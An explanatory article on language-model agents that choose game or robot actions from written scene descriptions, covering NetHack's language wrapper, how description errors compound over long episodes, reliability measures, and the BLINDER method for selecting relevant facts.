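# Language-model agents that act on text descriptions of visual scenes

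## How a language model plays from a written description of a scene

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it can control a game character or a robot if other software converts images into text and text into actions. At each step, a program describes the screen or camera image in a few sentences. The model receives this description along with its task and outputs an action, such as "move southwest". Another program carries out the action, and the cycle repeats with a description of the new scene. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or a limit on the number of steps.

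The describer is whatever writes the sentences that make up the description of the scene, and the actor is the language model that picks the action. The harness is the software that supplies descriptions to the actor, keeps a memory of earlier steps, lists the available actions and passes on the actor's answer. This division helps distinguish two kinds of error when an episode fails. A perception error occurs when the actor's choice rested on something false about the scene or the actor lacked a fact it needed. A decision error occurs when the actor had the facts for a good choice and still chose badly.

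### The games and the table

Much of the research uses NetHack, a single-player dungeon game that draws its world with keyboard characters. The player descends through more than 50 levels, which the game generates anew each time, to fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games, reports that a winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps and that people need years to master it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced the programming interface that researchers use to access the game.

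A full game of NetHack tests many skills at once. Meta AI's *MiniHack* is a toolkit that uses NetHack's parts to build small tasks, such as a maze, a corridor with monsters or a room with lava across the middle.

Grid worlds are simpler still. MiniGrid and the related BabyAI put an agent in rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors, and BabyAI adds an instruction in English, such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key". Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. Craftax extends it to nine floors.

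The table task comes from *Selective Perception* (Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues, 2023). A small mobile robot had to put household objects in a required left-to-right order on a table divided into two rows of five cells. The table held seven to nine objects, but only two to four were part of the task. The robot succeeded if it put these in order within ten moves.

### One turn of the loop

A game keeps an exact record of its world, called the internal game state, which includes where each monster stands and how many hit points remain. A robot has no such record and must start from a camera image. The describer turns the game state or the image into text, and the harness assembles a prompt around it. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) gives a typical recent example for text games. Its prompt contains the task, the current state, a memory of the episode, some learned skills, the recent history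 and the exact list of legal actions, which changes from turn to turn. The model must copy one action from the list and give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

The history included in the prompt has to be limited because it can grow very long. Paglieri and colleagues estimated that a single demonstration of NetHack play can take upwards of 700,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to write out. Their harness therefore keeps only the last 16 observations. For NetHack, it reduces the older ones to the game's messages and the description of the surroundings, and includes the character's statistics and belongings only for the current turn. In BabyAI, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) kept even less history in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*. Their actor carries only its own previous plan from one step to the next, so the prompt stays the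 same length however long the episode runs.

The actor's answer can name a primitive action or a skill. A primitive action is the smallest the environment offers, such as one step north. A skill is a named program that carries out many primitive actions. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) built 78 skills for NetHack, including "explore" and "fight_melee". A skill runs until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. The actor gets a new description and another choice only after the skill stops. Similarly, with the table robot, the actor writes "move the ball to position C", and conventional software calculates the arm movements.

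### Who writes the description

The safest way to describe a scene is with a program that reads the game's internal state. Barring bugs, it writes nothing false because it doesn't have to interpret a picture, but it can still cause perception errors by leaving things out. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many NetHack interfaces for agents without language partly or completely hide the game's menus. An agent using such an interface may try to walk and instead select items in a menu that the interface doesn't show.

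A character map, or ASCII map, lays the scene out as a grid with one keyboard character for each square. In games it also normally comes from the internal state, so it avoids errors from misread pictures, but it compresses the scene. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison because it renders the same Craftax states in several ways. Craftax's own text output lists all 99 squares around the player with their coordinates, in lines such as "-3, -1: tree". The character map shows the same squares in their places and adds a legend, but it uses a single symbol for grass and path, and a creature hides whatever it stands on.

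NetHack's map loses more information as text. The game distinguishes nearly 6,000 kinds of thing by number and draws them with ordinary characters in 16 colours. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that some characters stand for different monsters or objects depending on their colour. The colour is lost when a harness pastes the map into a prompt as plain text.

A robot's describer has to interpret an image, so its description can be false. Nottingham and colleagues used an off-the-shelf neural network that outlines and labels the objects in a photograph. Their program used each object's position, measured by a depth camera, to work out which cell of the table it occupied. The program then used templates to write a sentence relating each cell to every other, such as "the orange is to the right of the apple". Ten cells, each related to the other nine, make 90 sentences. The templates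 don't introduce errors, but they repeat the network's mistakes. Each cell appears in 18 of the 90 sentences, so a mislabeled bottle puts a wrong name into 18 of them, and the text doesn't show that these errors share a cause.

A captioning model, a network trained to describe pictures in sentences, needs no templates or fixed list of relations, but nothing guarantees that its description matches the scene. It can leave out the object that matters, put it on the wrong side, or mention something that is not there.

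Rewriting text with a language model carries the same risk, even when the original text is accurate. Nottingham and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter model summarise NetHack descriptions for the current task. In one example, the apple was a short way to the east-southeast, but the summary read "You have an apple." An actor that relies on this summary will try to eat an apple it is not holding. The BabyAI agent of Fernandes and colleagues carries the same risk, because one model call condenses the game's rule-based description and a second call picks the action from the result.

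### How the NetHack wrapper puts squares into words

Most language-model work on NetHack relies on a language wrapper that Goodger, Vamplew and colleagues published for both NetHack and MiniHack in *A NetHack Learning Environment Language Wrapper for Autonomous Agents* (2023). The wrapper reads the numeric map, the status line, the terminal's characters, the inventory and the cursor position. It then produces text describing the surroundings, the current message, the character's statistics, the inventory and the thing under the cursor. The message text includes any open menu, which other interfaces leave out.

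The wrapper also lets the agent name its actions in words, such as "west" for the key h. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) explains that the hardest version of the NetHack task offers 121 possible actions at each step.

The PyPI documentation for the *Nethack Learning Environment Language Wrapper* shows a small room beside the text that the wrapper makes from it. The @ marks the player.

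```
---------
.....@.%|
|...d...|
|.......|
|=......|
----+----
```

The description gives every object a distance word and one of sixteen compass directions. The % two squares to the right becomes "egg very near east". The d, one square down and one to the left, becomes "tame little dog adjacent southwest". The =, four columns left and three rows down, becomes "black onyx ring near westsouthwest", and the opening at the left edge, five squares away, becomes "doorway near west". In this example, one square counts as "adjacent", two as "very near" and three to five as "near". The darkness beyond the doorway is "far".

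The scheme is precise close up and vague further out. Exactly sixteen squares lie at a distance of two, one for each compass direction, so "very near south southwest" can mean only the square two rows down and one column left. At distances of three to five there are 96 squares, so each of the sixteen directions covers six on average. An actor that reads "near east southeast" knows roughly where to head but not how many steps to take. This may be part of why Paglieri and colleagues put a character map next to the sentences for NetHack and MiniHack, though the reason they give is that NetHack was never meant to be played through language alone.

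### A worked step: the potion and the lava

Nottingham and colleagues print the wrapper's whole output for the start of one MiniHack task. The actor's instructions are to "pick up and drink the potion and navigate to the stairs down". Lava separates the player from the stairs. Drinking the potion makes the player float, but the description gives only its appearance, "effervescent". A good part of the plan therefore comes from the wording of the task.

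A full description states every fact that the describer can produce, relevant or not. This one has 34 statements and a greeting. Five statements list what the character carries, including a club, a sling and 25 rocks. Another 22 give statistics, from strength and hunger to the number of the dungeon. Seven concern the room, and three of those are about walls. The remaining four are what the task turns on:

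- the potion is "very near south southwest"
- the stairs down are "near east southeast"
- there is lava "very near" in four directions, from east-northeast round to southeast
- there is more lava "near south southeast"

These phrases, together with the moves that the actor went on to make, fix the layout. In NetHack's usual symbols (! for the potion, } for lava, > for the stairs down) the relevant part of the room looks like this:

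```
...}..
.@.}..
...}.>
!..}..
...}..
```

The stairs lie almost due east, so an actor that headed straight for them would step into the lava on its second move. That would be a decision error, since the description places lava to the east. The potion is two squares south and one west, so a single step southwest brings the player directly above it. In the run that Nottingham and colleagues print, the actor answered "move southwest", and the next description placed the potion "adjacent south". The actor then moved south, picked the potion up, drank it, floated four squares east across the lava and stepped northeast onto the stairs, taking nine actions.

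The actor in that run received a selected description, which contained only the facts that a trained filter had judged relevant. On the first turn, these were three facts about the room and one about a sling, so the actor did not have to find the four useful facts among 34.

### Getting an action out of the model

The actor in the potion run was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The harness gave it a few solved examples, the task, the description and a list of admissible actions, which are those the environment accepts in the current state. GPT-3.5 then wrote out one of these actions as its answer.

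Nottingham and colleagues also used a smaller model, Flan-T5, that never wrote anything. Its prompt ended with "You choose to:", and the harness calculated how likely the model was to continue with each admissible action. A plain product of probabilities would favour short names. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of one half. An action of two tokens then scores 0.25, while "pick up an effervescent potion", at perhaps eight tokens, scores 0.004. The remedy is the geometric mean over the n tokens of the name:

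score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Both actions in the example now score one half. The harness converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, then samples an action according to those probabilities.

Scoring rules out illegal actions because the model can choose only from a list of admissible ones. The list must be complete, and the harness needs the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell models as an online service do not always provide. Longer lists also take more computation, but the lists for the table are short. Seven objects and three empty cells give 21 possible moves, and nine objects and one empty cell give nine. Scoring also doesn't let the model reason in writing before choosing, unless the harness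 adds a separate step. Current agents mostly write their answers instead of scoring a list.

*GameWorld* (2026) divides invalid written answers into two kinds. In the first, the harness cannot find an action in the reply because the model rambled or stopped partway. In the second, the reply contains a clear action that the rules do not allow. Strong models still make the second kind of error when a move's legality depends on the position. *AutoHarness* (2026) lists how often models make legal moves in text games. GPT-5.2, since superseded, made legal moves 100% of the time in Tower of Hanoi, 81% in Minesweeper and 60% in a peg-jumping puzzle. With more reasoning, it reached 100% in Minesweeper and 78% in the peg-jumping puzzle.

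Harnesses deal with invalid answers in quite different ways:

- **Ask again.** The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) retries a malformed reply and gives up after 60 attempts.
- **Substitute something legal.** The same simulator turns an illegal bet into a call or, failing that, a fold. Paglieri and colleagues tell the model that its action was invalid, log the event and execute a default, which may be to do nothing or to go north.
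- **Charge for it.** In the environments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues an invalid reply uses up a turn.
- **Block it.** The software layer in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) checks each action against the rules and either executes it or returns a message to the model.

These choices affect what a score measures. With substitution, the score includes the effects, good or bad, of moves that the model did not choose. For example, a default step north can take the agent into lava. Retries hide unreliability that would show up as lost turns in a setup without them.

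A reply such as "nothing happens" may not tell the model what it did wrong. *RewardFlow* (2026) describes this problem in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, where an ineffective command can return a generic message and no new description of the room. Small models sometimes repeat a failed call. To prevent this, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tests an explicit instruction not to repeat the call, a harness that replaces the failed call in the transcript with a short account of the error, and a block on generating the same string again.

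### Why text, then and now

In 2022 and 2023, a text description was the only practical way to connect a capable general model to a game or a robot. Nottingham and colleagues explain that most language models used as actors accepted only text, and that those that accepted images tended to work in one domain, performed poorly outside it and were often not publicly available.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are now common, but researchers still use written descriptions. Cupiał and colleagues gave the wrapper's sentences and a character map to all 14 models in their 2026 NetHack study. Text makes it easy to check what information the actor had when it chose an action, and in a simulator it rules out misread images as a cause of failure. Models can also perform better with text. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models on the full game of Craftax,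 and all three scored higher on average with the character map than with pixels. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower with Craftax's own square-by-square listing than with pixels.

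## What a description must contain, and how small errors add up

The standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its world is the partially observable Markov decision process. Fernandes and colleagues use it for their BabyAI agent. In plain notation, its parts are:

- the state s, which is everything true of the world at this moment, seen or unseen
- the action a, and a rule T for how the state changes after it (partly by chance in NetHack)
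- the observation o, which is what reaches the agent, and a rule Z that produces it
- the reward R, which in BabyAI is 1 for a finished task and 0 for a failed one
- the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The agent aims to maximize its expected sum of discounted rewards. With the BabyAI discount of 0.9, a success ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

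An agent that works from text has one more stage. The describer is a function d that turns the observation into a description, x = d(o), and the actor picks its action from x:

s → o → x → a

Facts can drop out at either of the first two arrows. Some never reach the observation, such as what an unfamiliar potion does, and the describer may leave out others. The actor can't recover a lost fact from x but may still have it from an earlier step if the harness kept the history.

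### Two rooms with the same description

Suppose the player is floating between two strips of lava, with just enough time left to cross one of them. The stairs lie beyond the lava, to the west in half of all such rooms and to the east in the other half:

```
>}.@.}.        .}.@.}>
```

A describer that gives directions for lava but only distances for stairs writes the same text for both rooms: lava very near east and west, stairs down near. The actor has nothing else to go on, so it heads east with the same probability p in both. Its overall chance of success is

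½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p = ½

whatever p is. No actor can be reliably right in both rooms, and a stronger model or a better prompt doesn't help. Adding the direction of the stairs raises the limit from 50% to 100%.

The limit depends on how common each situation is. If the stairs were to the east in 90% of the rooms, an actor that always went east would succeed 90% of the time and fail in all the rest. A reader could not tell from this high average that the description lacked a necessary fact.

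The hidden menus that ICLR Blogposts reported on are a real case of two situations that look alike to the agent.

An actor with a few turns to spare could find out which side the stairs are on in the lava rooms by taking one step west, which would keep it on its own side of the lava. The text would change to "very near" if the stairs were to the west, because they would then be within two squares, and would stay "near" if they were to the east. An ambiguous description therefore does the most damage when the actor has to commit to an action before it can test anything.

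### Which distinctions a description can drop

Many situations can share a description without any loss. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, worked out when a decision-maker can treat different states as one. They assumed that it knows the full state to begin with, so their result applies most directly to a describer that reads the whole internal game state. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates their five rules. From strictest to loosest, two states may share a label if:

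- every action brings the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group of merged states
- every action is worth the same in both, whatever policy the actor follows afterwards
- every action is worth the same in both, provided the actor plays perfectly afterwards
- the two states have the same best action, and it is worth the same in both
- the two states have the same best action, whatever it is worth

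The best policy for the merged problem is also a best policy for the original one, except under the loosest rule. For example, a junction might lead to two corridors, both described as "corridor". Walking on is right in both, but one reaches the stairs in five steps and the other in fifty. The shared label does no harm if the player is already in a corridor and knows to walk on. But an actor that learns the value of "corridor" from experience gets one average figure for both, so it can't use that figure to choose between them at the junction. A description used for learning or planning ahead therefore has to preserve more information than a description used only to prompt the next move.

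All five rules refer to rewards or best actions, which depend on the task. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who doesn't need to think about where the car is. The car's location is essential for someone leaving for work. In the potion room, the sling and the 25 rocks don't matter for crossing the lava, but they would if the task were to kill a monster on the far side.

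The relevant facts also change within an episode. Before the player drinks the potion, the lava's position determines which moves are safe. That position hardly matters while the player floats, but it becomes vital again as the potion wears off. A fixed list of relevant facts for each task can therefore include too much at one step and too little at another.

### How many squares fit one phrase

The NetHack wrapper can also describe different situations the same way, because several squares can share one direction phrase. The documentation on PyPI gives examples of the phrases but not the rule behind them. In one example, the black onyx ring lay four columns left of the player and three rows down, about 37 degrees below due west, and the wrapper's phrase was "westsouthwest". If the wrapper divided the compass into sixteen equal slices, the phrase would have been "southwest", which would start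 at 33.75 degrees. The example fits a rule in which the eight main directions cover only squares exactly in line with the player, straight or diagonal, and the in-between directions cover all the rest.

If that is the rule, and "near" means three to five squares away, "near east southeast" fits nine squares, marked x here:

```
@.....
...xxx
...xxx
....xx
.....x
```

"Near east" fits only three squares, as does "near southeast".

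The difference between the nine squares does not matter when the agent is walking across an open room. A step east or southeast brings it closer to all of them, and the phrases become exact as it gets closer.

For throwing or shooting, the phrases happen to show which monsters the agent can aim at. Missiles in NetHack fly along the eight main directions, so a monster "near east" is in the line of fire and one "near east southeast" is not.

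The vagueness matters when the actor needs to know where two things are relative to each other. If the stairs and a square of lava are both "near east southeast", the lava may be on the way to the stairs or behind them. The vagueness also matters when the actor has to count steps before it moves, for instance to plan a whole route.

The ambiguity grows with distance. The map in *The NetHack Learning Environment* has 21 rows and 79 columns, or 1,659 squares. For a player at the centre, 1,538 of them are more than five squares away, an average of 96 for each of the 16 compass directions. The character map that Cupiał and colleagues provide with the sentences removes the ambiguity if the model can count rows and columns correctly.

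### Why extra facts can hurt a language model

In theory, adding true statements to a short description never hurts an ideal decision-maker, apart from the extra reading. It can ignore the additions and keep using the best rule for choosing actions from the short description, so the best score it can achieve doesn't fall. The score may rise if the additions distinguish situations that the short text described identically.

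A language model cannot ignore text in this way. Everything in the prompt affects how it calculates the next token, so an irrelevant sentence about a sling can change the probability of "move southwest". Nottingham and colleagues found that full descriptions can lower an actor's success rate for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored lower on Craftax with the square-by-square listing than with the less informative character map, which suggests the same effect.

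Models can also benefit from being given facts they could already infer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, paired a planner model, which sets a sub-goal, with an actor model that carries it out. They gave the actor extra text while keeping the sub-goal and its view of the scene the same. With no extra text, a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made a first move towards a reachable sub-goal 32.2% of the time. When they added a stronger model's statement of the task-relevant facts, the rate rose to 80.9%. An ideal actor would have gained little or nothing from these facts, because they were all of a kind that could be inferred from the view it already had. Adding facts that were not critical to the sub-goal made little difference (35.8%), so extra text doesn't always do harm.

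The wording and layout of a description can matter as well as its content. *From Text to Space* (2025) describes a test in which a model has to move towards a goal on a grid, with positions given in six formats, including coordinates and prose. All six carry the same spatial information, so any difference in score comes from how the model handles the text.

Theory can therefore identify which facts a description must keep, but it can't determine the best length, which depends on the model that reads it. Nottingham and colleagues define a description as any subset of the true statements about the scene. The 34 statements about the potion room have about 17 billion subsets, too many to test them all. They judge a subset by how likely a particular actor is to choose an expert's action after reading it.

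### How errors add up over a long run

A good description at one step isn't enough, since an episode can last for hundreds or thousands of steps. If an agent is right at each step with probability q, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of n steps without an error is qⁿ. An agent with q = 0.99 would then get through 100 steps without an error in about 37% of runs.

| Correct at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
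|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The agent can make a mistake at any step because the description is inadequate or because the actor chooses badly. If the description is adequate at 99% of steps, and the actor chooses well from 99% of adequate descriptions, the agent is right at about 98% of steps. At that rate, only 13% of 100-step runs would be free of errors.

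Cupiał and colleagues limit their NetHack episodes to 5,000 steps. For half of all 5,000-step episodes to be free of errors, an agent could make only about one error every 7,200 steps. Skills ease this requirement because the model makes fewer choices. If a skill covered 20 primitive actions on average, the model would make 250 choices instead of 5,000. If 99% of its choices were correct, about 8% of episodes would contain no bad choice, compared with practically none if it chose at every step. The programs that carry out the skills would also have to be reliable.

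Errors are rarely independent. An object detector that mislabels a bottle in one photograph will probably mislabel it in the next, because neither the bottle nor the detector has changed. A wrong plan that stays in the prompt can also mislead the actor for many steps. The way errors are distributed across runs greatly affects how many runs are free of them. Suppose that 99% of 100-step runs contain no errors and the remaining 1% are wrong at every step. The agent is right at 99% of steps, and 99% of runs are free of errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent. If every run instead contained exactly one error, accuracy per step would again be 99%, but no run would be free of errors.

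### Errors that an agent can and cannot undo

A run with errors can still succeed. A step in the wrong direction across an empty room wastes a turn or two, and the next description shows the actor where it is. The skills of Cupiał and colleagues make recovery easier because they return control to the actor when something goes wrong, including when a hostile monster comes within reach. The harness can also report that a skill took no steps, so the actor can learn that its choice didn't work. Even so, errors that are harmless on their own can end a run if there are enough of them, because an episode stops after 150 steps without progress.

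Other errors are final. In NetHack, a step into lava can end the run at once. A dead character can't come back unless the player has backed up the saved game, according to LinuxLinks' *NetHack*.

An error can also make a game unwinnable without ending it. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, Li, Zhang and colleagues show an actor that misread a box's position as one column too far right. The correct moves were right and then up, but the actor pushed right twice, which left the puzzle impossible to solve.

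The chance of surviving depends on the rate of fatal errors. If 1% of steps contain an error and one error in ten is fatal, an agent completes 100 steps without a fatal error in 90.5% of runs, again assuming independence. With the same accuracy per step, an agent can therefore succeed far more often in an empty room than on a narrow path through lava. Predicting its success rate requires knowing which errors it makes as well as how many.

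### Three measures of reliability

Researchers can summarise repeated attempts at a task in three ways. For an agent that succeeds with probability p at each of k independent attempts, they are:

- average success: p
- at least one success in k attempts, often written pass@k: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- success in all k attempts, often written pass^k: pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on average has about a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and a 5.8% chance of succeeding in all eight. The same agent can therefore look almost perfect or very unreliable, depending on which measure is used.

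Counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds is a fair test when failure does little harm and someone can recognise a good attempt, as with a puzzle in a simulator. It is a poor test of a robot that has to clear a table correctly every day, because success in every attempt is closer to what the owner needs. In a game with permanent death, it counts successes that come after a failed attempt, when the character would already be dead.

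The average alone doesn't determine the other two figures when a test contains many different levels. An agent might have a 70% chance of solving each level, which gives the figures above. Or it might always solve 70% of the levels and never solve the rest. Its average would still be 70%, but so would the other two figures, because further attempts at a level would never change the result.

Repeated attempts at the same levels can distinguish these cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 200 Sokoban levels eight times, though their main score for the game is the average. Fernandes and colleagues ran 20 starting positions six times each for their BabyAI tests. The resulting 120 episodes cover only 20 starting positions, so they are better for measuring how consistent an agent is on a given level than for predicting how it would do on new ones.

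## Experiments that change which facts the model is told

The simplest way to test how much text suits a particular actor is to keep the game and the actor the same and change the description. Nottingham and colleagues ran an early controlled study of this kind in 2023. Their method, BLINDER (Brief Language INputs for DEcision-making Responses), learns to select facts from a full description. They compared its selections with full descriptions, summaries by another model, and facts a person had picked.

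### How BLINDER selects facts

BLINDER works on a list of short statements, each giving one fact about the scene, such as "Dexterity: 13". The method assumes that every statement on the list is true. A language model separate from the actor reads the task and a set of facts and outputs a number, the value, which estimates how useful a description built on those facts will be. The selection then goes step by step:

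1. Start with an empty description.
2. Try adding each unused fact on its own and compute the value of the result.
3. Keep the fact that gives the highest value, provided that the value goes up.
4. Repeat until no remaining fact raises the value or no facts remain.

The next fact is the ω that maximizes V(x ∪ {ω}, τ), where x is the description so far, τ is the task and V is the value. The settings also limit a description to ten facts in NetHack and five for the robot.

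The value model learns from rewards, which come from the actor. Nottingham and colleagues recorded expert play and saved the true facts, the task and the expert's action at every step. A finished description earns a reward equal to the probability that the actor picks the expert's action after reading it:

R(x, τ) = average of P(a* | x, τ)

Here a* is the expert's action, and the average is taken over the recorded steps of the same task at which every fact in x was true. Suppose the expert began the potion task by moving southwest. If the actor gives that move a 20% chance when given the full description and a 50% chance when given a description of three facts, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.5. Computing these rewards doesn't require anyone to mark which facts are relevant.

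Averaging the reward favours descriptions that fit only one moment. "You have 25 uncursed rocks" is true at almost every step of a run, so its reward is averaged over all the different actions the expert took. Adding "Time: 1" limits the description to the first turn. This may be one reason BLINDER often selects facts that look useless to a person.

Nottingham and colleagues built descriptions at random, ran the actor on them once, and trained the value model to predict the final reward from the partial descriptions. The value of a partial description is therefore its average reward after random additions. Ideally, it would be the reward earned after adding the best remaining facts, but estimating that would mean running the actor repeatedly as the selection improved, which takes a lot of compute.

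Averaging over random additions can help when two facts are useful only as a pair. A rule that adds one fact at a time could miss both, but with random additions each fact gets some credit because the other sometimes follows. The drawback is that an irrelevant fact hardly changes the average, since the random additions already contain many irrelevant facts. A small error in the estimate is then enough for it to be included.

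### A choice among four facts

The example below uses four facts from the first turn of the potion task, with invented values. Each row lists the facts selected so far and their value, then the value after adding each remaining fact.

| Selected so far | + potion | + lava | + stairs | + rocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (0.15) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | add potion |
| potion (0.42) | | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 | add lava |
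| potion, lava (0.53) | | | 0.56 | 0.52 | add stairs |
| potion, lava, stairs (0.56) | | | | 0.54 | stop |

The method leaves out the rocks because adding them would lower the value from 0.56 to 0.54. It never removes a fact once added, so an early choice stays even if a later one makes it redundant.

The method reduces computation only slightly here, because four facts have only 16 subsets. The reduction is much larger for the potion room, which has 34 statements. With a cap of ten facts, BLINDER computes at most 34 + 33 + … + 25 = 295 values for candidate additions, compared with about 209 million possible descriptions.

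### The NetHack comparison

Nottingham and colleagues trained BLINDER on five MiniHack tasks. In one, the player crosses a small room with a monster in it. In two others, the player eats or wears an item, and in the last two, the player crosses lava using a potion or ring they already carry. The training data came from five expert runs per task. These runs contain 148 pairs of a state and an expert action in total, which took a person less than an hour to collect.

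The five test tasks were new and harder. In two, the player had to eat a pear or wear shoes, in larger rooms with monsters and distracting objects. The other three were lava crossings in which the player first had to pick up the potion, ring or boots. The boots did not appear in training.

The study used two actors, the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5. Only Flan-T5 supplied rewards for training, so GPT-3.5 tested whether the selections also suited another model. The descriptions came in four kinds:

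- **Full.** The NetHack wrapper's whole output, with 30 to 40 facts.
- **Summarised.** A three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 summarised the relevant facts, without training for the job.
- **Hand-picked.** A person listed keywords for each task, and a program kept every fact that contained one of them.
- **Learned.** BLINDER's selection, with a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 as the value model.

BLINDER removed 83% of the facts on average and cut the context to about a sixth of its length. In the best case, its success rate was two and a half times the rate with full descriptions, a 150% increase.

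With Flan-T5 as the actor, BLINDER's learned selection did at least as well as the full and summarised descriptions on all five test tasks. With GPT-3.5, it beat both on three of the five. It also beat the hand-picked facts on the three lava-crossing tasks, but not on the pear or shoes tasks. The facts that matter in a lava crossing change once the player has the potion, but the keyword list used for the hand-picked facts stays the same throughout an episode. Nottingham and colleagues suggest that BLINDER did better there because it learned which facts matter at which point.

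Shorter descriptions also left room for more solved examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, and adding them raised its success further. This additional gain came from the extra examples and had little to do with reduced distraction.

The comparison did not include a random selection of facts of the same length as BLINDER's, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right facts and how much from having fewer of them. The summaries are a partial substitute because they were also short, but they could contain errors as well as omissions.

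### Crossing the lava with no mention of the stairs

The successful potion run in the appendix, with GPT-3.5 as the actor, shows what selection does in practice. The table separates the facts relevant to the task from the rest of the selected text.

| Turn | Relevant facts | Other facts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | potion very near south-southwest; stairs near east-southeast; lava near south-southeast | sling | move southwest |
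| 2 | potion adjacent south | sling, score, armour, flint stones | move south |
| 3 | potion on this square | sling, score, depth | pick up the potion |
| 4 | potion in the pack | sling, score, encumbrance | drink the potion |
| 5–8 | none | dexterity, flint stones, rocks | move east, each time |
| 9 | stairs adjacent northeast | flint stones, rocks | move northeast |

The selection already omitted the nearest lava on the first turn. The full description lists lava "very near" in four directions, including due east, but the selection kept only the lava further away to the south-southeast. An actor heading for the stairs would have had no warning of the lava on its path. The omission did no harm because GPT-3.5 went for the potion first, as the task told it to.

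The gap is larger on turns 5 to 8. The player was floating and had to cross the lava before the potion wore off. The selected text listed the player's dexterity, 16 flint stones and 25 rocks. It did not mention the stairs, the lava or the fact that the player was floating, yet the actor chose "move east" four times in a row.

Memory is an unlikely explanation because the printed prompt template has slots for the task, the current description and the list of admissible actions, but none for earlier turns. The solved examples in the prompt are a more likely explanation. If they show a player crossing lava eastwards, GPT-3.5 could have copied the direction. The list of admissible actions might also have narrowed the choice. Or the actor might have been lucky, since a printed run that succeeded is not a random sample.

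BLINDER could leave the stairs out because its reward depends only on whether the actor picks the expert's action. If the actor would move east anyway, a fact about the stairs adds nothing to the reward. The omission becomes a problem in a mirrored version of the level, where the text on turn 5 could be the same but the right move would be west. Nottingham and colleagues do not report a test with mirrored rooms.

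The run therefore supports only part of their explanation for the lava results. BLINDER did change its selection as the task progressed, dropping the potion once the player had drunk it. But it had also dropped the stairs on turn 2 and did not bring them back until the player was next to them.

### The robot on the table

The second test used a Stretch RE2, a light mobile robot from Hello Robot, on the table with two rows of five cells. Nottingham and colleagues trained BLINDER on 25 demonstrations of arranging two or three objects. They tested it with two, three or four objects that had not appeared in training. Only the order from left to right counted, so an object could end up in either row.

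A network called Mask R-CNN labelled the objects in the camera image, the templates turned those labels into 90 sentences, and BLINDER selected from them. The actor then named an object and an empty cell.

Learned selection again improved the actors' performance over full and summarised descriptions. One printed run shows how few sentences a good choice can need. The task was to arrange four objects in the order toothpaste, ball, bottle, soda. The table looked like this at the start, with the empty cells in brackets:

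```
apple   [C]          bottle   soda     water bottle
ball    toothpaste   [F]      orange   doughnut
```

The bottle and soda were already in order, but the ball was to the left of the toothpaste. BLINDER selected three of the 90 sentences. According to these, the bottle was to the right of cell C, cell C was directly behind the toothpaste, and cell C was to the right of and behind the ball. Together they imply that the ball could move to cell C and still be to the left of the bottle, and GPT-3.5 made that move.

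The ball's old cell, B, was now empty. On the second turn, BLINDER selected five sentences, including one that placed B to the left of the toothpaste and one that placed the ball behind the toothpaste. GPT-3.5 moved the toothpaste to B and finished the task in two of the ten moves allowed. Unlike the text on turns 5 to 8 of the potion run, these selections contained the facts that justified the moves.

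The assumption that every fact is true may also fail in the robot test, because the network can mislabel an object. BLINDER has no access to the image, so it can pass on such a mistake but not correct it.

### Limits of the 2023 study

The study's NetHack tasks took place in single rooms, and the expert needed about six actions per run on average, so the results are weak evidence about a game of thousands of steps. The value model had only 25 demonstrations in each domain. Both actors are much weaker than current models, and a stronger actor might ignore the sling and the rocks without help.

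BLINDER also selects only from the current turn's facts, so the actor gets no reminder of a staircase that has gone out of view. And it needs an expert who can already do the task. These limits are partly design choices, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 make different ones.

### Selecting what to carry forward

In November 2026, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, applied selection to the agent's whole history. Instead of a growing transcript of everything it has seen and done, their agent receives a short state, which a small Python program updates at each step:

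sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here φ is the program, sₜ₋₁ is the previous state, oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the last action. Such a program could store the position of the stairs on turn 1 and keep it in the prompt until the player reaches them, which BLINDER cannot do. The program also needs no extra model calls during play, and anyone can read it to see what it keeps and discards.

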